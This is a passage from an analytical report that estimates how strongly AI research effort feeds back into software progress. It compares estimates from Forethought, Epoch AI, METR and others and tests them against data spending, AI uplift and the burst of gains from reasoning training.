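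*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar difference in a model with several research organisations. When the organisations share improvements, progress in the whole field can become self-amplifying even if it would not in any single organisation.

### Data as an input

Staff numbers and compute also leave out the data that AI companies buy for post-training. These companies pay outside firms for expert-written answers, graded examples and reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with a simulated workspace and a way to score each attempt. Most of the people who make them are not on the AI company's staff. Software includes data, so their work contributes to software progress and should be counted as research effort.

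Spending on training data is no longer small. Ho's essay for Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, one of the main suppliers, had revenue of more than $1 billion as of August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including reinforcement learning environments. By comparison, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024.

A total for one date says nothing about growth, and Cunningham and colleagues describe existing estimates of data spending as minimal. They suggest building a partial series from the revenue of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Until someone does, an analyst can only test how much the omission might matter. Suppose that data accounts for 20 percent of research spending:

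- If data spending grows about 3.2-fold a year, as fast as the other inputs combined, leaving it out makes no difference and r stays at 2.0.
- If it grows 10-fold a year, r falls to 1.7.
- If it only doubles each year, r rises to 2.2.

Data spending probably grew faster than the other inputs as reasoning training spread, because demand for reinforcement learning environments started from a low base. Leaving data spending out therefore probably makes r too high. But part of the growth in spending may reflect higher pay for scarce experts, so spending could grow 10-fold while the amount of useful data grows much less.

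An r estimated while data purchases were growing describes progress with a growing supply of data, so it may not predict progress well if that growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that better filtering of pretraining text was probably a one-time gain, but that AI systems could help design post-training data. If AI systems can make good environments themselves, data will grow along with AI labour. If the work still needs human experts, a limited supply of data could slow the feedback loop, as a limited supply of chips could.

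### Work done by AI systems

AI systems now do some of the research too. Cunningham and colleagues account for this with a separate input, the compute that a company uses to run AI for its own research. This input's contribution to growth in research effort is its share of research spending multiplied by its growth rate. They found no public data on that share.

OpenAI has published one growth figure, reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The effect on total effort depends on the starting share. Suppose the share rose from 0.05 percent of research spending to 5 percent. Multiplying the final share by the natural log of the growth gives 0.05 × 4.6, or 0.23, which is about 26 percent more effort. This overstates the increase because the share was far below 5 percent for most of the period. Adding up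 the contribution as the share rises gives only about 0.05, or 5 percent more effort.

This method counts chips, so it misses the extra work a better model does on the same chips. It also values AI at what the company pays for it, which may be far below what the AI's work is worth when the technology is new. Researchers have therefore tried to measure uplift directly, meaning the ratio of how much a person gets done with AI to how much they get done without it.

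Anthropic has published the most striking numbers, all self-reported. Its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to calculate the uplift in a researcher's total output, though some of his colleagues dispute the analysis. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI did not speed up the rest of their work. If neither kind of work easily replaces the other, but neither is a strict bottleneck, total output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so the uplift is √8, or about 2.8 times.

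Kwa's estimate of uplift hardly changes with how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. When substitution is hard, researchers spend the time they save on other tasks, so code could have grown 8-fold only if AI made coding itself more than 20 times faster. When substitution is easy, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speed-up is enough. Across the middle of this range, the estimate stays within 3 percent of 2.8. The 8-fold growth also rules out the strictest bottleneck, in which every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, because the amount of code could not even have doubled in that case.

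Lines of code are an imperfect measure. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.8 lowers the uplift estimate to about 2. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5.

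Anthropic's own assessment sounds much lower. Its April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview described AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling of the overall pace of the company's AI progress. Anthropic has not published its method. Kwa points out that overall progress depends on compute as well as labour. He uses an estimate from Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55, so doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold increase in effective labour. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of a third, it would take about an 8-fold increase. Effective labour could therefore have grown a lot without doubling the pace of progress.

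### Evidence from outside the AI companies

METR's experiments found smaller effects. In its early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025. Developers from the original study now took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval that also included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI may have been missing from the experiment.

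Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers to three versions of the question were between 1.4 and 2 times. The median reported increase in speed was 3 times. Speed could rise more than value if people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an unnecessary interactive dashboard. METR also checked seven respondents who had claimed gains of 10-fold or more. It could see public work from only two, and it judged both of their claims exaggerated.

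Survey respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Few of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

In a third approach, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions from seven staff members and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a loose upper limit on the true uplift.

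The evidence is consistent with little uplift before 2025 and an uplift of perhaps 1.5 to 2.5 by the first half of 2026, with larger gains at companies that have the best models. The low end is based on experiments that may have missed those who benefit most, and the high end is based on self-reports.

### AI labour in the estimate of r

Growth in effective labour depends on how much uplift rose over the period, not on its level at the end. Headcount at OpenAI grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year. If AI also doubled each researcher's output within the year, that adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, so effective labour grew at 1.54. Total effort then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 1.54, or about 1.38, and r is 2.3 / 1.38, or about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of uplift, all with software progress of 10 times a year.

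| Assumed effect of AI on labour | Growth in effective labour | Growth in total effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (headcount only) | 0.85 | 1.15 | 2.0 |
| Uplift rises from 1 to 1.3 over two years, ending in March 2025 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 1.9 |
| Uplift rises from 1.3 to 2 in the year to March 2026, as in METR's survey | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.8 |
| AI doubles effective labour within one year | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.7 |
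| Uplift follows the square root of Anthropic's code output, late 2025 to mid-2026, at a yearly rate | 2.01 | 1.53 | 1.5 |

The yearly rates of software progress in recent benchmark studies mostly cover 2023 to 2025, so the second row matches them best. Whitfill and Wu likewise assumed no AI labour before 2025, although they considered 2024 a borderline case. Dividing progress from those years by effort that includes the 2026 uplift would make r too low. Using the last row would require a measure of progress from the same few months.

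The table counts doubling a researcher's speed the same as doubling the number of researchers. But Kwa estimates speed, and under Greenblatt's discount for parallel work, doubling researchers' speed is equivalent to having about 2.7 times as many of them. The fourth row would then give 1.6 instead of 1.7. METR's survey offers some evidence against such a large discount. METR asked people how many copies of themselves without AI would replace them, and the answers were not clearly higher than their answers about time, although a discount for parallel work should have made them higher.

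An analyst who adds AI uplift to research labour should also subtract the compute used to run the AI from the compute available for experiments. Otherwise, the same compute is counted twice. This correction was negligible while coding agents used a tiny share of research compute, but 100-fold growth in six months could soon make it matter.

Cunningham and colleagues use uplift to test whether the feedback loop already sustains itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. With an r of 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic had when it launched its coding agent in February 2025. If uplift rose from nothing to the 4-fold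 gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, the increase was 9 percent per point, which is below the 15 percent threshold.

With a higher r, the loop needs less growth in research effort to sustain itself. At an r of 1.7, it needs about 9 percent per point, which matches the increase implied by the 4-fold figure. But that figure is the engineers' estimate of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, and labour is only part of research effort. With a weight of a third for labour, total effort rises by about 3 percent per point, well short of what the loop needs even at the higher r.

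## Recalculating the parameter with post-training included

Analysts have added post-training to r in two ways. Forethought takes an estimate from another field and multiplies it by an allowance for post-training, along with several other adjustments. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho keeps the usual calculation but replaces the pretraining rate of software progress with a faster one that covers all of training. Both methods raise r, but by different amounts, and the results are hard to compare because they use different units and describe different dates.

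### Forethought's chain of adjustments

Forethought's August 2025 estimate starts from Erdil and colleagues' r of about 1.4 for computer vision. Two upward adjustments and three downward ones bring it to 1.2.

| Step | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | | 1.4 | Measured progress and a count of authors |
| Converting training efficiency into research labour | × 2 | 2.8 | Toy experiments (1.7) and human productivity studies (2.5), weighted by judgement |
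| Post-training | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Slower growth in compute for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| Fixed scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measured rates of progress in image recognition |
| Returns that worsen by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 | A guess about how far software is from its limits |

Forethought makes these reductions to estimate the r that would apply once AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. Developers can now run more GPT-3-sized experiments each year, and that growth would stop. Forethought makes only a small reduction for this, because it argues that the most valuable experiments are about as large as the best models' training runs, so their number has not been rising anyway, and that experiments are much less of a bottleneck in post-training. The second argument has weakened since reinforcement learning began to use as much compute as pretraining,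 as it apparently did for Grok 4.

The hardware reduction concerns another benefit of growing compute, which is that bigger machines let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had searched before. Forethought estimates this benefit by comparing two measurements of progress on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI looked only at a fixed level of performance, which removes most of the benefit of growing scale, and found a doubling every 16 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7.

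For the last step, Forethought guesses that software could improve by about ten more orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits. It assumes that r falls linearly to zero over that span, so each tenfold improvement takes 0.17 off an r of 1.7. Three such improvements by 2030 lower r by about 0.5, to 1.2. Forethought says the linear assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. In a variant that simulates the years before full automation, it skips this step and uses 1.7, with a range from 0.57 to 5.1, because the simulation already accounts for the easy improvements being used up. Forethought's estimate of r is therefore 1.7 for roughly the present and 1.2 for the time when AI takes over the research.

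The final range of 0.4 to 3.6 is 1.2 divided and multiplied by 3. Forethought did not calculate it from the uncertainty in each step. Forethought gives equal probability to every doubling of r within the range, so the chance that r is above 1 is 58 percent, which it rounds to 60.

### The allowance for post-training

Forethought gives reasons for the factor of 1.45 but does not derive it. It weighs the value of faster thinking against the possible diminishing returns mentioned earlier. Davidson had guessed that post-training would multiply r by somewhere between 1 and 2, and 1.45 is near the middle of that range. In an appendix, Forethought also shortens the doubling time of training efficiency by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, from 8 or 9 months to 6, to allow for post-training. The two adjustments agree, but they probably reflect the same judgement, so their agreement is not independent support.

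The conclusion depends on the factor of 1.45, which is the least documented step in the chain. Every step amounts to a multiplication, since subtracting 0.5 from 1.7 is the same as multiplying by about 0.7. Removing the 1.45 therefore lowers the median r from 1.2 to 1.2 / 1.45, or 0.83, which is below the threshold of 1. If the range around it is just as wide, the chance that r is above 1 falls from 58 to 41 percent.

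Forethought doubles r to convert training efficiency into research labour and then multiplies the result by 1.45. If the 1.45 describes extra gains in training efficiency, this calculation also implicitly assumes that the full conversion factor of 2 applies to post-training. But reasoning models write much longer answers, which cut that factor from 2 to 1 in the earlier example with 10 times the tokens.

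Applying a factor of 1 to all of the post-training part changes the sum as follows:

- Pretraining contributes 1.4 × 2, or 2.8.
- Post-training contributes 1.4 × 0.45 × 1, or 0.63, instead of 1.26.
- The total is 3.4 instead of 4.06, and the three reductions bring it down to about 1.0.

This test is harsh because post-training also includes techniques that do not lengthen answers. The 1.45 figure may already include an adjustment for the extra tokens. Forethought does not say whether it does, so readers can't tell whether its median should be 1.2 or closer to 1.

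The original 1.4 compares progress in computer vision with the number of authors in the field. Forethought adds gains from post-training without adding the people who produced them, which is correct only if post-training research effort grew about as fast as the number of vision authors. If it grew faster, which seems likely for a field that barely existed before 2022, the right multiplier is below 1.45. An estimate based on a company's total inputs avoids this problem.

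### Replacing the rate of software progress

Ho claims in the essay for Epoch AI that moving from 3 to 10 times a year raises r "several-fold", which would make an explosion look much more likely.

Ho credits Eth and Davidson with the criticism of the old rate, but their correction was much smaller than his. Their rate of 4 times a year raises r by about a third. Ho's further increase to 10 times a year rests on his best guess.

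The new rate also applies to fewer estimates than Ho's wording suggests. The results for computer vision, Stockfish and the logic solvers use those fields' own rates of progress, so a faster rate for language models doesn't change them. It does change the estimate based on OpenAI's inputs, where r is the natural logarithm of the yearly rate, divided by growth in research effort. The table keeps that growth at 1.15 a year and changes only the rate.

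| Software progress per year | Where the rate comes from | r | Compared with 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pretraining only | 0.96 | 1 |
| 4 times | Eth and Davidson's allowance for post-training | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 times | Between the two main model-based estimates | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues' statistical model | 1.56 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess for all training | 2.0 | 2.1 |
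| 16 times | Scher's median | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 60 times | Scher's weighted average | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Scher's two rates partly measure how quickly followers catch up with existing models, so the r values they give, 2.4 and 3.6, are too high for the frontier. Across Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times a year, r ranges from 0.6 to 3.4. The best-supported rates, from 3.6 to 6 times a year, give an r between 1.1 and 1.6.

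In the table, raising software progress from 3 to 10 times a year increases r by a factor of 2.1, which is less than "several-fold" suggests. Ho does not show a calculation, but he may have had in mind the 3.3-fold rise in the yearly rate. Tripling r would take software progress of about 27 times a year, which is inside Ho's interval but far above his best guess. With either increase r is above 1, since even 4 times a year is enough, but the smaller one leaves less room for the reductions that apply on fixed compute.

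Ho's caveat that progress may have sped up only recently also applies to the r of 2.0 in the table. OpenAI's inputs cover about three years, from 2022 to 2025, and the rate in the formula should be the average over those years. Suppose software improved 3 times a year at first and 10 times a year later. If the faster rate held for only the last year, the average growth rate is (1.1 + 1.1 + 2.3) / 3, or 1.5, and r is 1.3. If it held for the last two years, r is about 1.65. The 2.0 is right only if software improved 10 times a year for the whole period, including the time before the first reasoning models. The faster rate could also be temporary, which would make any of these figures a poor guide to later years.

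Ho also argues that estimates of r are too high when they attribute all measured progress to research effort. The transformer's advantage increases with scale, so growing compute produced part of that progress. He writes that, as far as he knows, no existing model of the explosion accounts for this. Forethought's hardware step does adjust for it, but with a single factor from image recognition. The same problem may affect post-training. Ho suggests that reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, and became important only at the scale of GPT-4.

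Ho proposed the largest upward revision of r, but after weighing both arguments he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before he studied the question. He doesn't think compute bottlenecks rule it out, though.

### How the two methods compare

With effort unchanged, r rises in proportion to the growth rate of software, so each multiplier on r corresponds to a yearly rate of software progress. Multiplying the growth rate by 1.45 turns 3 times a year into 4.9 times a year. Forethought's unexplained number corresponds to software progress of about 5 times a year, which is a reasonable central value given the benchmark evidence. Ho's best guess corresponds to a multiplier of 2.1, slightly above the top of Davidson's original range.

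The final figures, 1.2 from Forethought and 2.0 from Ho's rate, are not directly comparable. Forethought's r measures doublings per doubling of research labour on fixed chips in about 2030, while the table's r measures doublings of training efficiency while staff and chips were both growing. A fair comparison uses Forethought's figure before its reductions and without its conversion to research labour. That figure is 1.4 × 1.45, or 2.0, the same as the table's result for 10 times a year. The match is a coincidence, because Forethought multiplies a higher starting figure from another field by a modest allowance, while the other calculation starts from 0.96 and doubles it. Using Forethought's 1.45 with OpenAI's inputs would give 1.4.

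Putting Ho's faster rate into Forethought's chain barely changes the final r, which goes from 1.2 to 1.24. Raising the multiplier from 1.45 to 2.1 increases r before the last step from 1.7 to 2.5, but faster progress also brings software closer to its limits by 2030. In five years at 10 times a year, software would go through five of its ten remaining tenfold improvements instead of three, and r would lose half its value.

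The table below repeats this for other rates, keeping Forethought's other steps and assuming that the rate stays constant for five years.

| Software progress per year | r before the last step | Tenfold improvements by 2030 | r in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 times | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 16 times | 3.0 | 6 | 1.2 |

Under these assumptions, even very fast post-training progress can't push the 2030 value much above 1.2. That result depends on the guess about how far software can still improve. If it could improve by 16 factors of ten, the top of Forethought's range for the improvement left after AI takes over the research, then progress of 10 times a year would give a value of 1.7 in 2030. Forethought's own rate of 4 times a year produces a 1,000-fold gain in five years, which matches three of the ten tenfold improvements. An analyst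 who changes the post-training allowance but leaves the last step at 0.5 counts the faster progress where it raises r but not where it lowers r.

### Time horizons in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of AI research that includes post-training without a separate adjustment. The group measures capability in effective compute, the training compute that today's methods would need to match a given model. It estimates effective compute from METR's time horizons, so any technique that lets a model finish longer tasks counts as software progress, whether it comes from pretraining or post-training.

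By the model's estimate, GPT-5 has about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. Compute and software together therefore grew roughly 45-fold a year. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, as it did for the largest training runs, software contributed a factor of 10 a year. OpenAI's compute probably grew more slowly than that, since GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the software share is probably larger. This method gives a rate of software progress at least as high as Ho's. But time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks with checkable results, where reasoning training helps most, so the figure probably overstates progress on other research work.

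Software efficiency in the model follows a law of motion like the one in the toy case, with λ = 1, so r = 1/β. The model splits research effort into coding labour, compute for experiments, and "research taste" (the ability to choose good experiments). Progress can accelerate through better taste alone if each doubling of effective compute doubles taste more than β times. This is the earlier condition m · r > 1, with m measured in taste instead of labour. Faster software progress for the same growth in effort implies a lower β, which makes the condition easier to meet.

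With parameter values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, the condition holds with a probability of 38 percent. This estimate is lower than Forethought's 60 percent, but it covers only acceleration through taste. The median simulation takes five years to get from AI that can automate coding to superintelligence. Lifland's forecast for this step, which also considers factors outside the model, is two years. The growth rate of software efficiency in 2024 is among the inputs that most affect the simulated duration, so the result still depends on uncertain estimates of recent progress.

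### An r of 1 from pretraining data

The most recent calibration leaves out post-training. Cunningham and colleagues get their r of 1 from the pretraining rate, although their summary of the evidence also lists 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole software stack. They leave the recent surge in AI-run coding out of effort, partly because their rate of progress dates from a 2024 study. This keeps progress and effort matched in time, but the result describes an earlier period and still compares pretraining gains with company-wide effort.

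With the whole-stack rates and the same growth in effort, their test for a self-sustaining loop, a 15 percent rise in research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, becomes easier to pass:

- At 3.5 times a year, r is 1.14 and each point must raise effort by 13.5 percent.
- At 10 times a year, r is 2.1 and each point must raise effort by about 7 percent.

The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself survives the inclusion of post-training, but by a much smaller margin than an r of 1 implies. At the higher rate, the 9 percent implied by engineers' own reports would pass the test for a self-sustaining loop, but that figure counts only the gain in labour. At an r of 2.1, the loop would sustain itself only if labour had a weight of at least 0.84, compared with the weight of a third from OpenAI's spending.

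In a note published by METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They write that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration because they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

### One r for several kinds of software

Every estimate so far treats software as a single quantity, which is harder to defend once post-training is included. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which overall efficiency depends on two algorithms, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Suppose total compute is the sum of what the two algorithms use, and both use the same amount at the start. Doubling the efficiency of one raises overall efficiency by a third. Doubling it again brings overall efficiency to 1.6 times its starting level, and further improvements to that algorithm alone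 can never bring it to 2 times.

They expect AI to help most where checking the results takes few resources, as in getting better answers out of an existing model, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. Post-training includes much of the work that takes few resources to check. If pretraining and post-training limit each other, a high r for the two together would fall once AI had improved the easier part and progress depended on the harder one.

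The same paper's appendix separates training efficiency from inference efficiency, the efficiency of running a model. This suits reasoning models better than a single measure because it separates the gain in ability from the extra compute used for longer answers. Better models help researchers improve both kinds of efficiency, and more efficient inference lets more AI researchers work on training. These two effects add together, so if the training effect had a strength of 0.8, below the threshold of 1, the inference effect would need to add only a little more than 0.2 for progress to accelerate by itself.

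The little evidence available suggests that the inference route is weak. METR gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train quickly. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. That result comes from a single run on one task, and it shows how much more agents achieve with extra spending, not how much more a better model would achieve. It is a reason to be careful with gains in running efficiency when estimating r, because more copies of the same AI researcher may add much less to research than their number implies.

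## Testing whether the early years of reasoning models bias the estimate upward

The recent rates of software progress come mostly from 2023 to 2026, when companies introduced reasoning training. Gains from a new method often come fastest at the start, before researchers have made the easy improvements. If that pace doesn't last, dividing it by the growth in research effort gives an r that is too high for later years.

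### A new method in the law of motion

A new method can act as a rise in θ, the scale constant in the law of motion. The same researchers, working on software of the same quality, then make faster progress, but r does not change because λ and β stay the same. Software efficiency grows faster at first, but higher efficiency makes further gains harder to find, so growth falls back towards its long-run rate, which is r times the growth rate of effort. The steady-state formula assumes that growth is already at this long-run rate, so using it during the burst overestimates r.

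Suppose that the true r is 0.96 and that effort grows at 1.15 a year, the rate for OpenAI's inputs. If λ is 0.6, the value Forethought uses in its simulations, then β is 0.625. In the long run, gA is 1.1, so software improves threefold a year. Now suppose that reasoning training roughly doubles θ, so that growth jumps to tenfold a year and gA to 2.3. After the jump, gA changes at a proportional rate of λ · gE − β · gA, or 0.69 − 0.625 · gA. It first falls at a rate of 75 percent a year, and the fall slows as gA approaches 1.1.

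| Time since the method arrived | Software progress per year at that moment | r from progress at that moment | r from average progress since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 times | 2.0 | |
| 1 year | 4.5 times | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 3.6 times | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 years | 3.3 times | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Long run | 3 times | 0.96 | 0.96 |

An analyst who made the estimate at the start would expect a strongly explosive feedback loop, while one who made it two years later would find r barely above the threshold. An average over the whole period stays high for longer because it includes the first months. Software's growth rate eventually returns to its old level, but software remains about 3.2 times as efficient as it would have been without the new method.

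How fast the estimate falls depends on λ. With the Stockfish estimate of λ = 0.39 and the same true r, the formula gives 1.4 after one year and 1.2 after two. With λ = 1, it gives 1.15 and 1.0. A burst can therefore inflate estimates for several years if λ is small.

A new method could also make later improvements easier to find, which would lower β and raise the true r. For software to keep improving tenfold a year with the same effort, β would have to fall from 0.625 to 0.30. On the day the method arrives, the data look the same whether β fell or only θ rose. Two years later, software improves tenfold a year if β fell and 3.6-fold a year if only θ rose.

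### How the length of the window changes r

Benchmark studies usually compare models released several years apart, so a one-time gain raises the measured rate more when the window is shorter. If software steadily improves by a factor of 3 each year and also gets a single tenfold gain, the central estimate for the first reasoning models, then it improves by a factor of 10 · 3^T over T years, and r is about 0.96 + 2.0/T.

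That calculation assumes that the gain arrives at once and doesn't change the pace of other progress. The law of motion allows two other cases. In one, the new method raises θ 4.2-fold, enough to make software ten times as efficient in the long run, and the gain arrives over several years. In the other, researchers found the method earlier than they otherwise would have, so θ stays the same and other progress slows after the jump until research effort catches up.

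| Window, starting when the gain arrives | Progress per year, gain simply added | r, gain simply added | r, if θ rises for good | r, if researchers found the gain early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 times | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 9.5 times | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 years | 5.3 times | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 years | 3.8 times | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

In the simple case, a two-year window gives nearly the same rate as Ho's best guess of 10 times a year. A three-year window gives 6.5 times a year, close to the 6 that Ho and colleagues estimated from models released between 2023 and 2025. Either a single tenfold gain from reasoning training, with nothing else changed, or a permanent rise to 6 times a year would produce about that estimate, and three years of data can't show which happened.

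If reasoning training was worth only a factor of 3 outside mathematics and coding, it adds about 1 to r over a one-year window and about 0.25 over a four-year window.

### The case for counting the burst

Leaving out the burst and using the older, steadier rate would bias r downward, because it would exclude the gains from reasoning training while still counting the research that produced them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, at least a year before it released one. The staff and chips for that work are in the company's inputs for 2022 to 2025. Leaving out post-training biases r downward in the same way.

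The older rate also contains bursts. Removing the 72 percent of the pretraining gain that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to the transformer cuts the growth rate from 1.1 to about 0.3, or progress of 1.4 times a year, and lowers the r based on OpenAI's inputs from 0.96 to 0.27. This calculation is rough, because the share and the growth rate come from different studies, but it shows that the 0.96 also includes a burst. An analyst who excludes reasoning training as a one-time event but keeps the transformer is treating two similar events differently, and that choice always lowers r.

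A major method does not deliver its whole gain when researchers discover it. In the experiments that Anson Ho discusses in his essay for Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If reasoning training also works better at larger scale, its gains will keep growing as companies build larger models, and cutting the data off after the first year or two would miss part of what the research achieved.

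The argument for counting the burst supports including reasoning training in the average, but not using the fastest two years as the average. Many people are now re-estimating r because of reasoning training, so the newest estimates tend to use windows that end shortly after a large gain, which can bias them upward.

### Averaging over several shifts

The natural compromise is to average over a period long enough to contain more than one major shift, which treats shifts as a regular product of research. If a shift brings a tenfold gain every N years, it adds 2.0/N to r at OpenAI's rate of effort growth, so a shift every four years adds 0.5 and a shift every ten years adds 0.2.

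There are very few past shifts from which to estimate N. Counting the transformer in 2017 and reasoning training in 2024 gives two in about eight years. If shifts arrive at random with a constant average frequency, the 90 percent interval for that frequency runs from one every 15 months to one every 22 years, and the corresponding addition to r ranges from 1.6 to 0.1. More careful statistics can't narrow this range much with only two events. Including smaller shifts, such as the 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text, adds events but requires judging how large a gain must be to count.

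An average also assumes that shifts keep arriving as research effort grows. In steady state, shifts come at a constant frequency while effort rises exponentially, so each shift takes many times more research than the last. If AI systems multiply the research effort, the law of motion implies that shifts come faster. That may be wrong for methods that were delayed by something other than a lack of research. If reasoning training needed models much larger than GPT-2, as Ho suggests, ten times as many researchers in 2019 might not have produced it much sooner.

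Future shifts could also bring larger or smaller gains than past ones. Forethought assumes that progress follows smooth trends. It does not model the possibility that superhuman AI finds a radically new approach, or that current methods stop yielding gains soon after AI takes over the research. It therefore expects its model to understate the chance of both very fast and very slow progress. An average over past shifts has the same limitation.

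Where the data are good enough, a model that allows for random jumps is an alternative to averaging. Erdil and colleagues used one for Stockfish, so the engine's 2020 jump did not have to raise their estimate of r. Applying the method to language models would need a similarly long record of efficiency, with compute for every training stage, and no company publishes one.

Without such data, a window of four years or more is a better basis for estimating r than the years since 2024. With one tenfold gain, such a window gives an r of about 1.5 or less, compared with 2.0 from Ho's best guess. If researchers merely found the gain early, the four-year estimate of r is close to 1.

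### Did reasoning compute catch up?

A burst of progress should fade once its cause is used up. One possible cause is the rapid growth of compute for reasoning training, which started from almost nothing. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "crossover point" early on a new method's scaling curve, when spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions.

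In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long this growth could continue. OpenAI had increased training compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in four months, a figure that apparently counted only reasoning training. Few other figures were public. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 had taken about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million, roughly 20 percent of the cost of pretraining its base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had used less than 1 percent of its base model's pretraining compute for reasoning training, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01 percent. But both were trained on examples written by other reasoning models, so they may be poor guides to the compute needed to advance the frontier.

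The largest training runs at the time used more than 10^26 operations, at least 170 times as many as R1's reinforcement learning. If reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in 7 to 11 months. Epoch AI therefore projected that it would reach the frontier of total training compute "perhaps within a year" and then grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year. Progress in reasoning models might slow then too, or earlier if developers ran out of suitable training problems. It could also continue if better data and algorithms had caused most of the gains.

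Reasoning training seems to have caught up with pretraining sooner than projected in at least one company. xAI's chart for Grok 4, two months later, showed reinforcement learning using as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* instead gives a range for Grok 4, from 10 percent of pretraining compute, Epoch AI's estimate for o3, to the 100 percent on the chart. For Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, it assumes a range of 1 to 100 percent. We therefore can't confirm from public data when reasoning training caught up across the industry. By late 2025, though, the leading companies probably had at most one more tenfold increase left before reinforcement learning dominated their training compute.

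If growth in reasoning compute had caused most of the burst, capability gains should have slowed in late 2025 or 2026.

### Two years of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is one place to look for a slowdown. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score over time. In the best fit, the score grew by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines fitted better than one in 80 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the statistical criterion.

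That interval for the date of the break ends in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1-preview, so the faster growth seems to predate reasoning models. This may be because the method requires the two lines to meet. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump in September 2024, the fit has to start the steeper line earlier to reach the higher scores. In a later analysis that lets the lines be separate, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for non-reasoning models. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the non-reasoning line in February 2024, close to the date from the connected fit. But the non-reasoning models of mid-2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 4 points below that extension, so on this index they belong to the slower trend.

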